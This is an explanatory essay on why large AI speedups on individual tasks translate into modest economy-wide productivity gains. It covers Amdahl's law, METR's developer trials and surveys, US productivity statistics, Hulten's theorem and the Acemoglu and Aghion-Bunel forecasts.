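# Why large AI speedups on single tasks can mean small gains overall

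## What is being added up when task speedups become an economic forecast?

Forecasts of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to economic output usually start with researchers timing people on a particular task, such as drafting a memo or fixing a software bug, with and without AI. Economists then combine many such measurements into a single estimate of the gain for a firm or a country, which tends to be far smaller than the gains on individual tasks. In late 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had Claude read 100,000 chat conversations and estimate how long the work in them would have taken without AI. Claude's estimates implied that AI cut the time by about 80%. From them Anthropic calculated that AI no better than that year's models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth in US output per hour for ten years, if everyone used it.

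A large speedup on one task can produce a small total gain. Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week and spends four of them writing memos. If an AI system lets her write a memo in a fifth of the time, her memos take 48 minutes instead of four hours, and her whole week's work takes 36.8 hours. If she uses the 3.2 hours she has saved to produce more memos and more of everything else in the same proportions as before, her total output is 40/36.8 = 1.087 times what it was, a gain of about 9%.

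The *speedup*, β, is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, so the analyst's speedup on memos is 5. The *time saving* is the fraction of the original time that AI removes, 1 − 1/β, which is 80% for memos. A task's *share*, s, is the fraction of working time it takes up (in other calculations, the fraction of wages or costs). Memos had a share of 10% before AI. The *aggregate gain* is the rise in total output from the same total inputs, which is 8.7% for the analyst.

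### One fast task in a week of slow ones

The same steps work for any share and any speedup. Call the original working time 1. The work that AI does not touch took 1 − s and still does. The work that AI speeds up took s and now takes s/β. The old amount of work therefore takes (1 − s) + s/β in total, and if the worker keeps the mix of tasks fixed, output in the original time rises to

output with AI ÷ output without AI = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/β)

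With s = 10% and β = 5, this is 1/(0.9 + 0.02), or 1.087. As the speedup grows without limit, s/β approaches zero and the result approaches 1/0.9, or 1.11. Even if memos took no time at all, the analyst would save only the four hours she used to spend on them, and her output would rise by 11%. A speedup of 5 on 20% of her time would raise it more, by 19%.

When AI speeds up several tasks, the new total time is the sum of each task's original time divided by its speedup, plus the time spent on everything else. Claude estimated for Anthropic that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and 15% analysing and rewriting programs. If AI made both activities five times as fast and didn't change the other 62% of the job, programmers would produce 1/(0.62 + 0.38/5) = 1.44 times as much. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas describes this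 unchanged work: a developer who writes code twice as fast still waits for code reviews, attends meetings and coordinates with teammates.

Engineers know the formula as Amdahl's law. Amdahl (1967) argued that joining many processors together would not make computers much faster. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were for "housekeeping", or managing data, which seemed to have to happen one step at a time. Amdahl thought a specially built machine might cut the housekeeping by half but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. The machine could therefore run at most five to seven times as fast, however many processors shared the rest of the work.

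Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but Gustafson (1988) wrote its argument as a formula in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, which disputed how the argument was being applied. At Sandia National Laboratories, three programs in which only 0.4 to 0.8% of the work had to run in sequence ran 1,016 to 1,021 times as fast on 1,024 processors. The formula allows a speedup of only about 110 to 200 for such programs. The formula is correct for a fixed amount of work, but the engineers used the bigger machine to run bigger simulations, with finer grids and more time steps, and almost all the added work could be split among the processors.

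Office workers may well behave like Sandia's engineers and do more of the tasks that have become faster. For that reason, Tom Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, treats the fixed-mix formula's result as the lower bound on the gain and β as the upper bound, provided people divide their time sensibly.

### Three ways to state one speedup

"80% less time", "five times as fast" and "400% more per hour" all describe the same speedup. If a task that took an hour now takes 12 minutes, five can be done in an hour instead of one, which is 400% more. Anthropic's summary describes Claude as speeding up tasks "by about 80%", but the underlying measure is 80% less time. A reader who took the phrase to mean 80% more speed would use a speedup factor β of 1.8 instead of 5 and, for a task with a 10% share, calculate a gain of 4.7% instead of 8.7%.

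The table converts some of the time savings Anthropic reports. The last column applies the fixed-mix formula to a task that took up 10% of working time before AI.

| Kind of work | Time saving | Speedup (β) | Extra output per hour on the task | Aggregate gain at a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking diagnostic images | 20% | 1.25 | 25% | 2.0% |
| Hardware issues | 56% | 2.3 | 127% | 5.9% |
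| Interpreting financial data | 80% | 5 | 400% | 8.7% |
| Healthcare assistance | 90% | 10 | 900% | 9.9% |
| Compiling information from reports | 95% | 20 | 1,900% | 10.5% |

Between the last two rows, the speedup doubles but the aggregate gain rises by only 0.6 percentage points. When a speedup is already large, an error of a few minutes in the time with AI can double it but hardly changes the hours saved. If t is the time saving, the fixed-mix formula simplifies to 1/(1 − s × t), so the gain depends only on the hours saved.

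### Averaging

Take two jobs of one hour each. AI does nothing for the first and makes the second nine times as fast. The speedups are 1 and 9, and their average is 5. But the two jobs together used to take 2 hours and now take 1 hour plus a ninth of an hour, or about 1.11 hours. The overall speedup is 2/1.11, or about 1.8.

Averaging the time savings of 0% and 89% gives the right answer here, a saving of 44%, which is a speedup of 1.8. This works because both jobs originally took equally long. For jobs of unequal length, each time saving needs a weight equal to the job's share of the original hours, and it is safest to skip averages and divide total time without AI by total time with it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this in a study of seven of its own technical staff. For each person's day, it divided the estimated hours an experienced engineer would have needed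 for the work by the hours the person spent on it with a coding agent.

The figure of 5 is correct for a different case, in which a worker using AI spends one hour on each kind of job. In the second hour the worker now does what used to take nine, so the two hours yield ten hours' worth of work, and ten divided by two is 5. An average of speedups is correct when the weights are hours worked *with* AI.

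A task's share of work time therefore means little unless we know whether it was measured before or after AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with an AI agent, at a speedup of 4, and four hours in meetings. The researcher does 16 hours' worth of coding and 4 of meetings, or 20 hours' worth of work in an 8-hour day, which is a speedup of 2.5. Here, coding takes up half the day after AI. If it had taken up half the day before AI, the fixed-mix formula would give a speedup of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4), or 1.6. For a speedup of 5 on 10% of the time, Cunningham calculates a fixed-mix gain of 8.7% if the 10% is the share before AI and 40% if it is the share after.

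### From one worker to a country

National statistics measure productivity, not speedups on individual tasks. *Labour productivity* is output per hour worked, and *total factor productivity* (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital together. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* explains the two with two invented firms. Alice employs ten people who dig a mile of trench a day by hand. Bob employs two people who dig the same mile a day with an excavator, so his labour productivity is five times Alice's. But the excavator costs as much as eight more employees, so both firms spend the same amount to dig the same trench, and their TFP is equal.

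A newspaper could quote growth in either labour productivity or TFP as "the productivity effect of AI", so the difference between them matters when comparing forecasts. Growth in labour productivity is roughly the sum of TFP growth, a contribution from growth in capital per hour worked and a contribution from changes in the make-up of the workforce, according to *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods handbook. Anthropic assumes that firms will invest more as AI raises their productivity, so it uses labour's share of 0.64 to convert its 1.8 points of labour productivity growth into about 1.1 points of TFP growth.

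The gain also depends on what the worker does with the freed time. If the analyst goes home 3.2 hours early each week and records the shorter hours, her output stays the same but her output per hour rises by 8.7%. If she stays at her desk and reads the news, neither changes.

To extend an estimate from one analyst to a whole workforce, a forecaster needs a list of what everybody does. Most use O*NET, a public database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It profiles more than 900 occupations and contains over 19,000 short task statements, about twenty per occupation. Its editors group these statements under some 2,000 detailed activities, then 325 broader ones, then 41. Even the task statements, the narrowest level, are broad. In a note on how people shift between tasks, METR (2026) cites one for secretaries that begins "Prepare invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements,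 and other documents". One memo is an *instance*, a particular piece of work. The O*NET statement is a *task category* that covers a great many instances, and AI may help with some of them far more than with others.

O*NET's *Task Statements* file marks each task as core or supplemental to its occupation but has no column for hours, so each task's share of work time has to come from another source. Anthropic asked Claude to estimate these shares.

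Occupations then need weights of their own, usually based on their share of the *wage bill*, the total that employers pay in wages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports 155.5 million US jobs with a mean wage of $69,770, for a wage bill of about $10.8 trillion. Fast food and counter workers hold 3.9 million of those jobs at a mean wage of $32,150, and registered nurses hold 3.4 million at $101,420. Although there are fewer nurses, they earn about 3.2% of the wage bill, compared with 1.2% for the counter workers. A tool that removed a tenth of every nurse's working time would save labour worth 0.32% of the national wage bill, while the same reduction for counter workers would save 0.12%. Wage weights assume that pay roughly reflects the value of what an hour of work produces. Economists often make this assumption, but individual jobs can easily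 violate it.

### The choices in between

Someone who has measured a speedup and wants a national figure must still settle the following:

- Which basket of tasks to time. People with cheap memos write more memos, so the work they do after AI differs from the work they did before it, and so does the speedup on each. Speed and value can also part ways: in a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported a speed change of 3 times, against medians of 1.4 to 2 times on the questions about value.
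- How broad to make the categories. Anthropic took the median of its time estimates within each O*NET task and assumed that the result held for every instance under that label, including those that nobody had brought to Claude.
- What weights to use, whether hours, headcounts, wages or costs, and whether from before or after AI. Anthropic used wages and estimated hours, following Hulten's theorem, an economic rule that weights each activity's gain by its share of total value. It set the gain to zero for every task missing from its sample, which pushes the total down if people use AI for those tasks in ways the sample did not catch.
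- The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how readily the mix of tasks shifts when their relative costs change. The fixed mix is the case of σ = 0. In Cunningham's calculations, a speedup of 5 on tasks that took 10% of the time before AI yields 8.7% with a fixed mix but 40% with σ = 2.
- How many people use AI, and how well. Anthropic's figure supposes that the whole US economy adopts it. Imas cites a survey by the consultancy BCG in which only 36% of workers felt that they had proper training in AI, and expects such obstacles to shrink as employers train their staff.
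- Over how many years to spread the gain, and how good to assume AI will be by the end. An extra 1.8% a year for ten years compounds to about 20%. The same 20% would come to 3.6% a year over five years or 0.9% a year over twenty. Anthropic also held the quality of AI constant for the whole decade, while stating that it expected rapid improvement, so on that count its estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

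## How large are the measured speedups, and how large is the measured effect on output?

Technical workers who answered a survey in early 2026 typically thought that AI let them work three times as fast. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, US output per hour rose by 2.4%, close to its average since 1947. Economists at the US Federal Reserve think AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. Some of this gap comes from how speedups on single tasks add up across the economy, and some from how researchers arrived at the threefold figure and how little most people use AI.

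### What workers report

Of the survey's 349 respondents, 129 were academics or PhD students, 87 were software engineers, 71 were researchers and 48 were founders or managers. Besides speed, METR asked about value in three ways. How many months would you have needed without AI to produce results as valuable as last month's? How many copies of you, without AI, would your team need to hire to replace you? What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI? METR worded the first and third questions so that the answers should roughly agree, but they differed noticeably. It had expected gains in speed to exceed gains in value, because people with AI take on work that is quick to do but not worth much.

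METR gives several reasons to distrust the answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff, who know its earlier research on how people misjudge AI's benefits, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents gave answers of 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the change.

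Respondents also looked back a year and estimated their gain for March 2025. The median estimate was 1.3 times the value. At that time, METR was running a trial that measured how long tasks took.

### What trials find

From February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, a speedup of 0.84. The developers believed AI was saving them time, and overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points on average. The trial is still good evidence that people misjudge their own speedups, but the models it tested are long out of date.

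METR began a second trial in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Range | Speedup (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Ten of the original group, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| New recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

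Both of the newer ranges include zero, so the trial on its own does not establish that AI helped. METR nevertheless thinks that it probably did, and by more than the table suggests, because developers had become reluctant to work without it. Some refused to take part. Among those who did, 30% to 50% told METR that they were keeping some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. (This is a share of developers, and METR thinks that only a minority of tasks went missing.)

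One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. A few such omissions can greatly change the measured speedup. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take 2 hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours without AI but 2 with it. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a speedup of 1.9. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial will show no speedup.

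METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up AI. Some developers abandoned tasks that were assigned to the no-AI condition, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, and struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this type of trial "now unreliable". METR could pay more for shorter trials, or choose the tasks itself. It could also assign each developer to work with or without AI for the whole trial, but then even more AI enthusiasts might refuse to join.

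The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for larger effects within the same data. AI sped up the work by 6% across the sample, by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, and by 25% for the developer who gained most. These figures are all far below the threefold speed reported in METR's survey. The survey came a few months later, when models were better, and developers may have withheld the tasks that AI would have sped up most from the experiment. I doubt those two differences explain the whole gap, given how badly the first group of developers judged their own speed.

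Gains in routine work are easier to measure. In a large field study, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support workers by about 14% on average. Novices gained far more, while the most experienced workers gained little. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) attributes the contrast with METR's first trial to the difficulty of checking the AI's work. A support worker can quickly tell whether a suggested reply is good, whereas a programmer has to review and correct code that may be wrong in plausible ways.

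The time a task takes with AI should include the time spent checking the output. If a memo takes an hour to write by hand, but 12 minutes to draft with AI and another 18 minutes to check, the speedup is 2x. Researchers who time only the drafting will report 5x.

### What firms report

In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at US firms for the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond. The executives said AI had raised productivity and expected larger gains to come, but measured gains were smaller than the gains they perceived. The benefits seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. If so, a forecast that counts only hours saved on existing tasks will miss some of the benefit.

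Tera Allas's *AI and productivity* cites a CEBR study in which adopting AI raised labour productivity at European firms by 4%, with no evidence of job losses. Allas also notes that well-managed firms are much more likely to adopt AI. Unless the researchers fully adjusted for that, some of the 4% may be due to good management.

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely between surveys. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share at about 18% at the end of 2025, based on a US Census Bureau survey that asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. A survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, summarised in American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, found 69% at around the same time. Surveys differ in their question wording, samples and weights. Large firms use AI more, so a survey that counts every firm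 equally will give a lower figure than one that gives more weight to large ones.

More than 40% of workers use AI on the job, but only about 10% use it every day. *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports these figures from a Federal Reserve staff paper. Firms tend to use AI in a few functions, such as IT, marketing and finance, and relatively little in research and development.

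### What the national statistics show

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a staff paper, that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth "appear to be small so far". The paper came out in November, but they did most of the analysis in June. US productivity has been growing faster in recent years, but they think the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. They expect large and lasting effects eventually.

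The newest official figures look stronger. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour outside farming grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. But a single quarter is a poor guide because the estimates get revised. The bureau first estimated 3.6% for the same quarter, and the revision raised growth over the whole year from 2.1% to 2.4%. An AI effect of a few tenths of a point a year would be no bigger than that revision.

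Output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment or work their people and machines harder. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) removes both influences. Its August update gives the following growth rates for US businesses, with quarterly figures annualised. The last column averages the four quarters.

| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
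| Labour productivity | 4.6% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| TFP | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% | −0.3% | 1.1% |
| Utilisation of labour and capital | 1.2% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| TFP adjusted for utilisation | 2.4% | 0.3% | −2.1% | −2.2% | −0.4% |

Labour productivity grew by 2% over the year, while the measure closest to technological progress fell slightly. This fall does not show that technology got worse, because quarterly estimates of utilisation are rough and the table stops just before the strong third quarter.

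A longer period smooths out some of the noise. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, compares the years since early 2023 with 2005 to 2022. Growth in output per hour rose from 1.5% to 2.5% a year. Investment and utilisation together contributed 1.3 percentage points of that 2.5%, nearly double their earlier contribution, while growth in utilisation-adjusted TFP rose only from 0.5% to 0.7%.

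Those figures give a rough bound on AI's effect. If AI caused the entire acceleration of one point a year, it had raised output per hour by about 3% by mid-2026. If it caused only the faster growth in TFP, the gain was well under 1%. Both calculations assume that growth would otherwise have stayed at its earlier average. The 3% figure also includes the effect of investment, including spending on data centres, which raises capital per hour worked whether or not AI speeds up anyone's tasks.

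Some economists read the national data more favourably. In March 2026, after a large upward revision, Imas concluded that the aggregate figures were beginning to show gains from AI. The weak TFP figures for the first half of 2026 count against this conclusion, though third-quarter labour productivity supports it.

### Explanations that do not depend on adding up

Even if every task speedup were correct and economists knew exactly how to combine them, the national effect could still be small for now because few people use AI much. Carollo and colleagues wrote only three and a half years after ChatGPT launched, and firms take time to retrain staff and reorganise their work. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in a Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, that productivity gains from earlier general-purpose technologies appeared years after the investment.

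Statisticians may also be missing some of the output, because in many services they infer it from revenue. If a law firm uses AI to draft twice as many contracts and halves its price for each, its revenue stays the same, and so does its measured output unless the price statistics reflect the cut. The hours a firm spends reorganising around AI also count as labour, but the improved organisation may not count as output. Soto and colleagues add that AI's contribution can be hard to trace when other industries use it as an input.

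The reported speedups could also be wrong. National data are a weak check on them, because the people reporting the largest gains are a small part of the workforce. If workers like those in METR's survey earned 5% of US wages (an invented figure) and AI made their work 1.4 times as valuable, national output would rise by about 2%, which is within the 3% bound. If AI doubled the value of their work, output would rise by 5%, which is too much to fit the data unless productivity would otherwise have slowed or the statistics are missing output.

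### Explanations that do

The fixed-mix formula from the analyst's memos also applies to firms. Soto and colleagues note that a 10% improvement on one task may not bring the firm a proportional gain if other parts of production are bottlenecks.

Allas describes a "ladder of leakage", with losses at each step from the task to the economy. A worker may let the saved time go unused. A team may keep its old roles, and a department may find the savings too scattered to change its staffing. Firms that do become more productive may be slow to win customers from their rivals. Finally, the economy's spending may shift towards activities whose productivity grows slowly. Some of these losses are temporary, since a manager can, for example, reassign a worker's spare hours the following year.

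### What the data can tell apart

We can't tell from national output totals whether few workers use AI or each user gains little from it. If 10% of workers use AI seriously and each produces 12% more, total output rises by 1.2%, assuming equal pay. It rises by the same amount if 40% use it and each produces 3% more. In both cases, AI could be making users five times as fast at the tasks they use it for. Those tasks would have taken up about 13% of each user's time before AI in the first case, and less than 4% in the second.

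The 4% gain at European firms that use AI comes from comparing firms, so low adoption elsewhere cannot explain why it is small. If the estimate is right, even adopters gain far less than the speedups on individual tasks would suggest. But a firm counts as an adopter even if only a few of its employees use AI, so limited use within firms could still explain the difference.

Comparisons between industries have produced mixed results. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that industries with more AI adoption have had faster productivity growth, but that adoption explains little of the national pickup. Li finds that professional services, where adoption is high, contributed more to growth than before the pandemic, while information, finance and education did not. Soto and colleagues find higher growth in industries more exposed to AI, but the pattern has changed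 little over time. Industries that were already growing quickly before ChatGPT may also adopt new software early, so their faster growth is weak evidence that AI raised their productivity.

Bottlenecks and lags are hard to tell apart at first because both keep growth low, but their effects should differ later. If firms are still learning, gains should grow even with the same AI models, as workers use them for more tasks and managers reorganise work around them. If the main constraint is necessary tasks that AI cannot speed up, gains should level off once firms have fully adopted the models. This is difficult to test because the models keep improving.

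The 1990s are a reason not to read too much into weak TFP. In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Abdelrahman and Foerster use a statistical model to estimate the probability that the US has entered a period of high productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the probability is 57% based on labour productivity but only 21% based on TFP. With data only up to 1997, when a boom that lasted into the early 2000s was already under way, labour productivity again pointed more strongly to high growth than TFP did, but neither showed for certain that the boom had begun.

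## How does Hulten's theorem turn savings on tasks into a national figure?

Most forecasts of AI's effect on national output multiply each gain by the share of the economy it applies to. The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 when this is valid. Under his theorem, a small improvement in one producer's productivity raises the whole economy's total factor productivity (TFP) by that improvement times the ratio of the producer's sales to GDP. If an industry with sales equal to 3% of GDP becomes 1% more productive, TFP rises by 0.03%. Economists who started from this rule have forecast ten-year gains from AI of 0.66%, 6.8% and 20%.

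Hulten based his weights on sales because producers supply one another. Suppose an economy's only final product is $100 of bread, and the bakery buys $40 of flour from a mill. If the mill gets 1% more flour out of the same resources, GDP rises by 0.4%. If the bakery gets 1% more bread out of its flour and labour, GDP rises by 1%. The two weights, 40% and 100%, add up to 140%. Forecasters who work with tasks instead use each task's share of total costs or wages, and those shares add up to 100%.

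### Why the share is the right weight

Suppose the analyst who writes memos for four of her 40 hours divides her week so that she produces as much as possible. The last minute she spends on memos is then worth as much as the last minute she spends on anything else. If it were worth less, she could produce more by moving that minute to other work.

Now AI lets her write memos 1% faster. If she keeps the same hours, she produces extra memos that would have taken her 2.4 minutes before. A minute is worth the same wherever she spends it, so her output rises by 2.4 minutes' worth in a week of 2,400 minutes, or 0.1%. That equals the memos' 10% share of her week times the 1% improvement.

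In symbols, let h₁ be her hours on memos, h₂ her other hours and w the value of one more hour, which is the same for both. If twice the hours would yield twice the output, her week's output is worth w × (h₁ + h₂). Making memos faster by a small fraction g is like giving her g × h₁ more hours for them, worth w × g × h₁. Dividing this gain by the value of the whole week gives

rise in output = g × h₁ / (h₁ + h₂) = s × g

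She may also want to divide her hours differently, since a minute on memos now produces more. If the improvement is small, doing so hardly affects her output. Suppose her output follows the Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard formula in economics in which each task's best share of time stays constant. If four hours on memos is best, spending five would lower her output by 0.3%, while spending four hours and six minutes would lower it by 0.003%. A deviation a tenth the size lowers output by about a hundredth as much, so Hulten's theorem can ignore small changes in how she divides her time.

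In a competitive economy, firms hire people and buy equipment until another dollar adds as much value in one use as in any other. In an essay for EconomicDynamics (2021), the economist David Baqaee calls the resulting rule, Hulten's theorem, "deceptively simple" because it doesn't depend on supply chains or how easy it is to find substitutes.

### What the derivation assumes

Hulten's theorem is reliable only for small changes. Baqaee points out that the US electricity industry and Walmart have about the same sales, roughly 3% of GDP each, so the theorem implies that a 1% change in productivity at either would have the same effect on output. But losing half the country's electricity would be far worse than losing half of Walmart, since shoppers can go to other stores. Spending on electricity would soar, while Walmart's sales would fall. Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi extended the theorem to account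 for these shifts in shares.

The derivation also assumes that people have already divided their resources well. Suppose the analyst's manager demands so many memos that the last hour spent on them is worth only half an hour of other work. If AI saves her 2.4 minutes and she spends them on other work, she gains 2.4 minutes' worth of output. If she writes more memos instead, she gains only 1.2 minutes' worth. Her share of time on memos is the same in both cases, so it cannot determine the gain.

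Real economies fall well short of the best division of workers. Firms with market power charge more than their costs and sell too little, so output would rise if some workers moved to them from elsewhere. EconomicDynamics estimates that removing all such markups would have raised US TFP by about 20% in 2015, and that better allocation of resources among firms accounted for about half of TFP growth between 1997 and 2014. If AI moves business towards or away from firms with high markups, it could easily raise or lower TFP by more than a forecast gain of 0.66%.

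Finally, the forecast depends on accurate shares, so a share twice as large as it should be doubles the forecast. The memos that take a tenth of the analyst's hours make up a tenth of the value of her work only if they are worth as much per hour as everything else she does.

### Large speedups

A speedup of 5 is not a small change, but it is possible to build one out of small changes. It takes about 162 successive improvements of 1% to make memos five times as fast. If memos still take 10% of the analyst's time after each improvement, each one adds 0.1% to her output, and together they add about 17.5%. The general formula is

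output with AI ÷ output without AI = β^s

or, in logarithms, a gain of s × ln β. Here, 5^0.1 is 1.175.

This is exact only if the share stays constant, so that the analyst still spends four hours on memos and writes five times as many. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) calls this assumption unit-elastic demand, meaning that when the cost of a task falls by 1%, people do 1% more of it. If the analyst instead keeps her old mix of work, memos shrink from 10% of her time to about 2%, so the later improvements apply to very little work and her total gain is only 8.7%. If she finds so many uses for memos that she spends more time on them, she gains more than 17.5%.

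Many forecasts skip the exponent and multiply the share by a single number for the size of the improvement. There are three obvious candidates.

| Speedup (β) | Time saving (1 − 1/β) | Logarithm (ln β) | Productivity gain (β − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 3.00 | 19.0 |

A forecaster can measure the gain on a task as the fraction of time saved, the natural logarithm of the speedup, or the speedup minus one. The choice hardly matters at a speedup of 1.1. At a speedup of 5, a task with a 10% share of GDP yields a national gain of 8%, 16% or 40%, respectively.

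Multiplying the analyst's four hours by 0.80 gives 3.2 hours, the time AI saves on the memos she used to write. Multiplying them by 4.0 gives 16 hours, the time AI saves if she now writes five times as many memos, which would have taken 20 hours without AI and take four with it. But she did not write most of those memos before, presumably because they were not worth the time, so counting all 16 hours usually overstates the gain. Using the logarithm gives 6.4 hours, because this calculation counts each additional memo as worth a little less than the one before.

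Multiplying by the productivity gain is correct only when σ is 2. Cunningham's calculation for that case gave the same 40%. A forecaster who uses β − 1 with shares from before AI is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that one task can fairly easily replace another.

### Acemoglu's 0.66%

Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimates that AI will raise TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The paper first circulated in 2024, and the estimate is a product of four factors:

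20% × 23% × 27% × 53.5% = 0.66%

Tasks that AI could speed up considerably produce about $20 of every $100 of GDP. Employers would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of this work, or $4.60. Labour accounts for 53.5% of that, or $2.46, and AI saves 27% of the labour cost, or 66 cents.

The 20% comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who estimated in 2023 which tasks language models could make significantly quicker. The 23% comes from Svanberg and colleagues, who studied computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images. They found that only 23% of the relevant tasks were worth automating at the costs of the time.

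The 27% is the average of two experimental results: 40% for Noy and Zhang's writing tasks and 14% for the customer support workers whom Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied. The first is a reduction in time taken, while the second is an increase in problems resolved per hour, equivalent to a time saving of 12%. Mixing the two measures makes little difference here, because averaging the time savings gives 26%.

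The calculation includes the labour share because AI saves workers' time but doesn't change the cost of their offices and equipment. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page with an interactive calculator, lists the share as 53.5%. The first draft gave a total of 0.71%, which is consistent with a share of 57%, and later papers copied the 57%. In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen warned readers that the 0.71% was for the whole decade, or about 0.07% a year. He thought a figure of 0.71 percentage points was plausible.

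Acemoglu thinks 0.66% may be too high because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn. Some of AI's future uses will be in hard tasks, where the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. He expects smaller savings on hard tasks and lowers the forecast to less than 0.53%. With the other factors unchanged, this is equivalent to lowering the average saving from 27% to about 22%.

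Acemoglu was still defending a figure of about 0.55% in June 2026, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He expected employers to automate only about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term. He argued that most studies still concentrate on easy, well-defined tasks, and that very large gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual work.

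The forecast is so low mainly because it applies AI to just under 5% of the economy, the product of the first two factors (20% and 23%). The 20% is a judgement about the language models of 2023 and the 23% is about the cost of a different technology, so neither is evidence about the AI of 2026. The argument about hard tasks might still hold for better models, but it accounts for only a fifth of the original estimate.

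### Aghion and Bunel's 6.8%

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put other numbers into the same formula:

60% × 50% × 40% × 57% = 6.8%

That is about 0.68 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's figure. The last column of the table shows Acemoglu's total with one of his factors at a time replaced by the higher value.

| Factor | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | 0.66% becomes |
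|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of that work where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |

The first two factors determine how much of the economy AI reaches, which is 4.6% in one forecast and 30% in the other, a 6.5-fold difference. The forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.5 on how much AI helps once someone uses it, so more experiments that time people on tasks would do little to bring the two forecasts together.

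The 60% figure comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund, who assessed the abilities that work requires rather than lists of tasks. Aghion and Bunel also cite two task-based estimates, 19.9% and 18.5%, and do not explain why they prefer the much higher one. To use their source's share of tasks as a share of GDP, they have to assume that exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few sectors. The 60% figure looks too high for the tasks that AI could already speed up in 2024, because a job can require abilities that AI has and still consist largely of tasks that AI does not shorten. A high figure is easier to defend as a forecast of what AI will be able to do later in the decade.

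They defend the 50% more carefully. Svanberg and colleagues' 23% estimate is based on a constant cost of AI, which is a strange assumption for a ten-year forecast, and it covers only computer vision, while the question is about AI in general. Computing costs had been falling by about 22% a year, and Svanberg and colleagues project that at that rate AI would become profitable for about half of the tasks within ten years. If costs fell by 50% a year, the share would be about 80%.

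Lichtenberg reports Acemoglu's counterargument that the cost of integrating AI can offset the gains. Cheaper chips do not make it cheaper to reorganise an office. Even if costs fell by 22% a year, or 92% over a decade, half of the tasks would still not be worth automating. On this factor, though, Aghion and Bunel are more convincing, since assuming no fall in costs at all is clearly too pessimistic.

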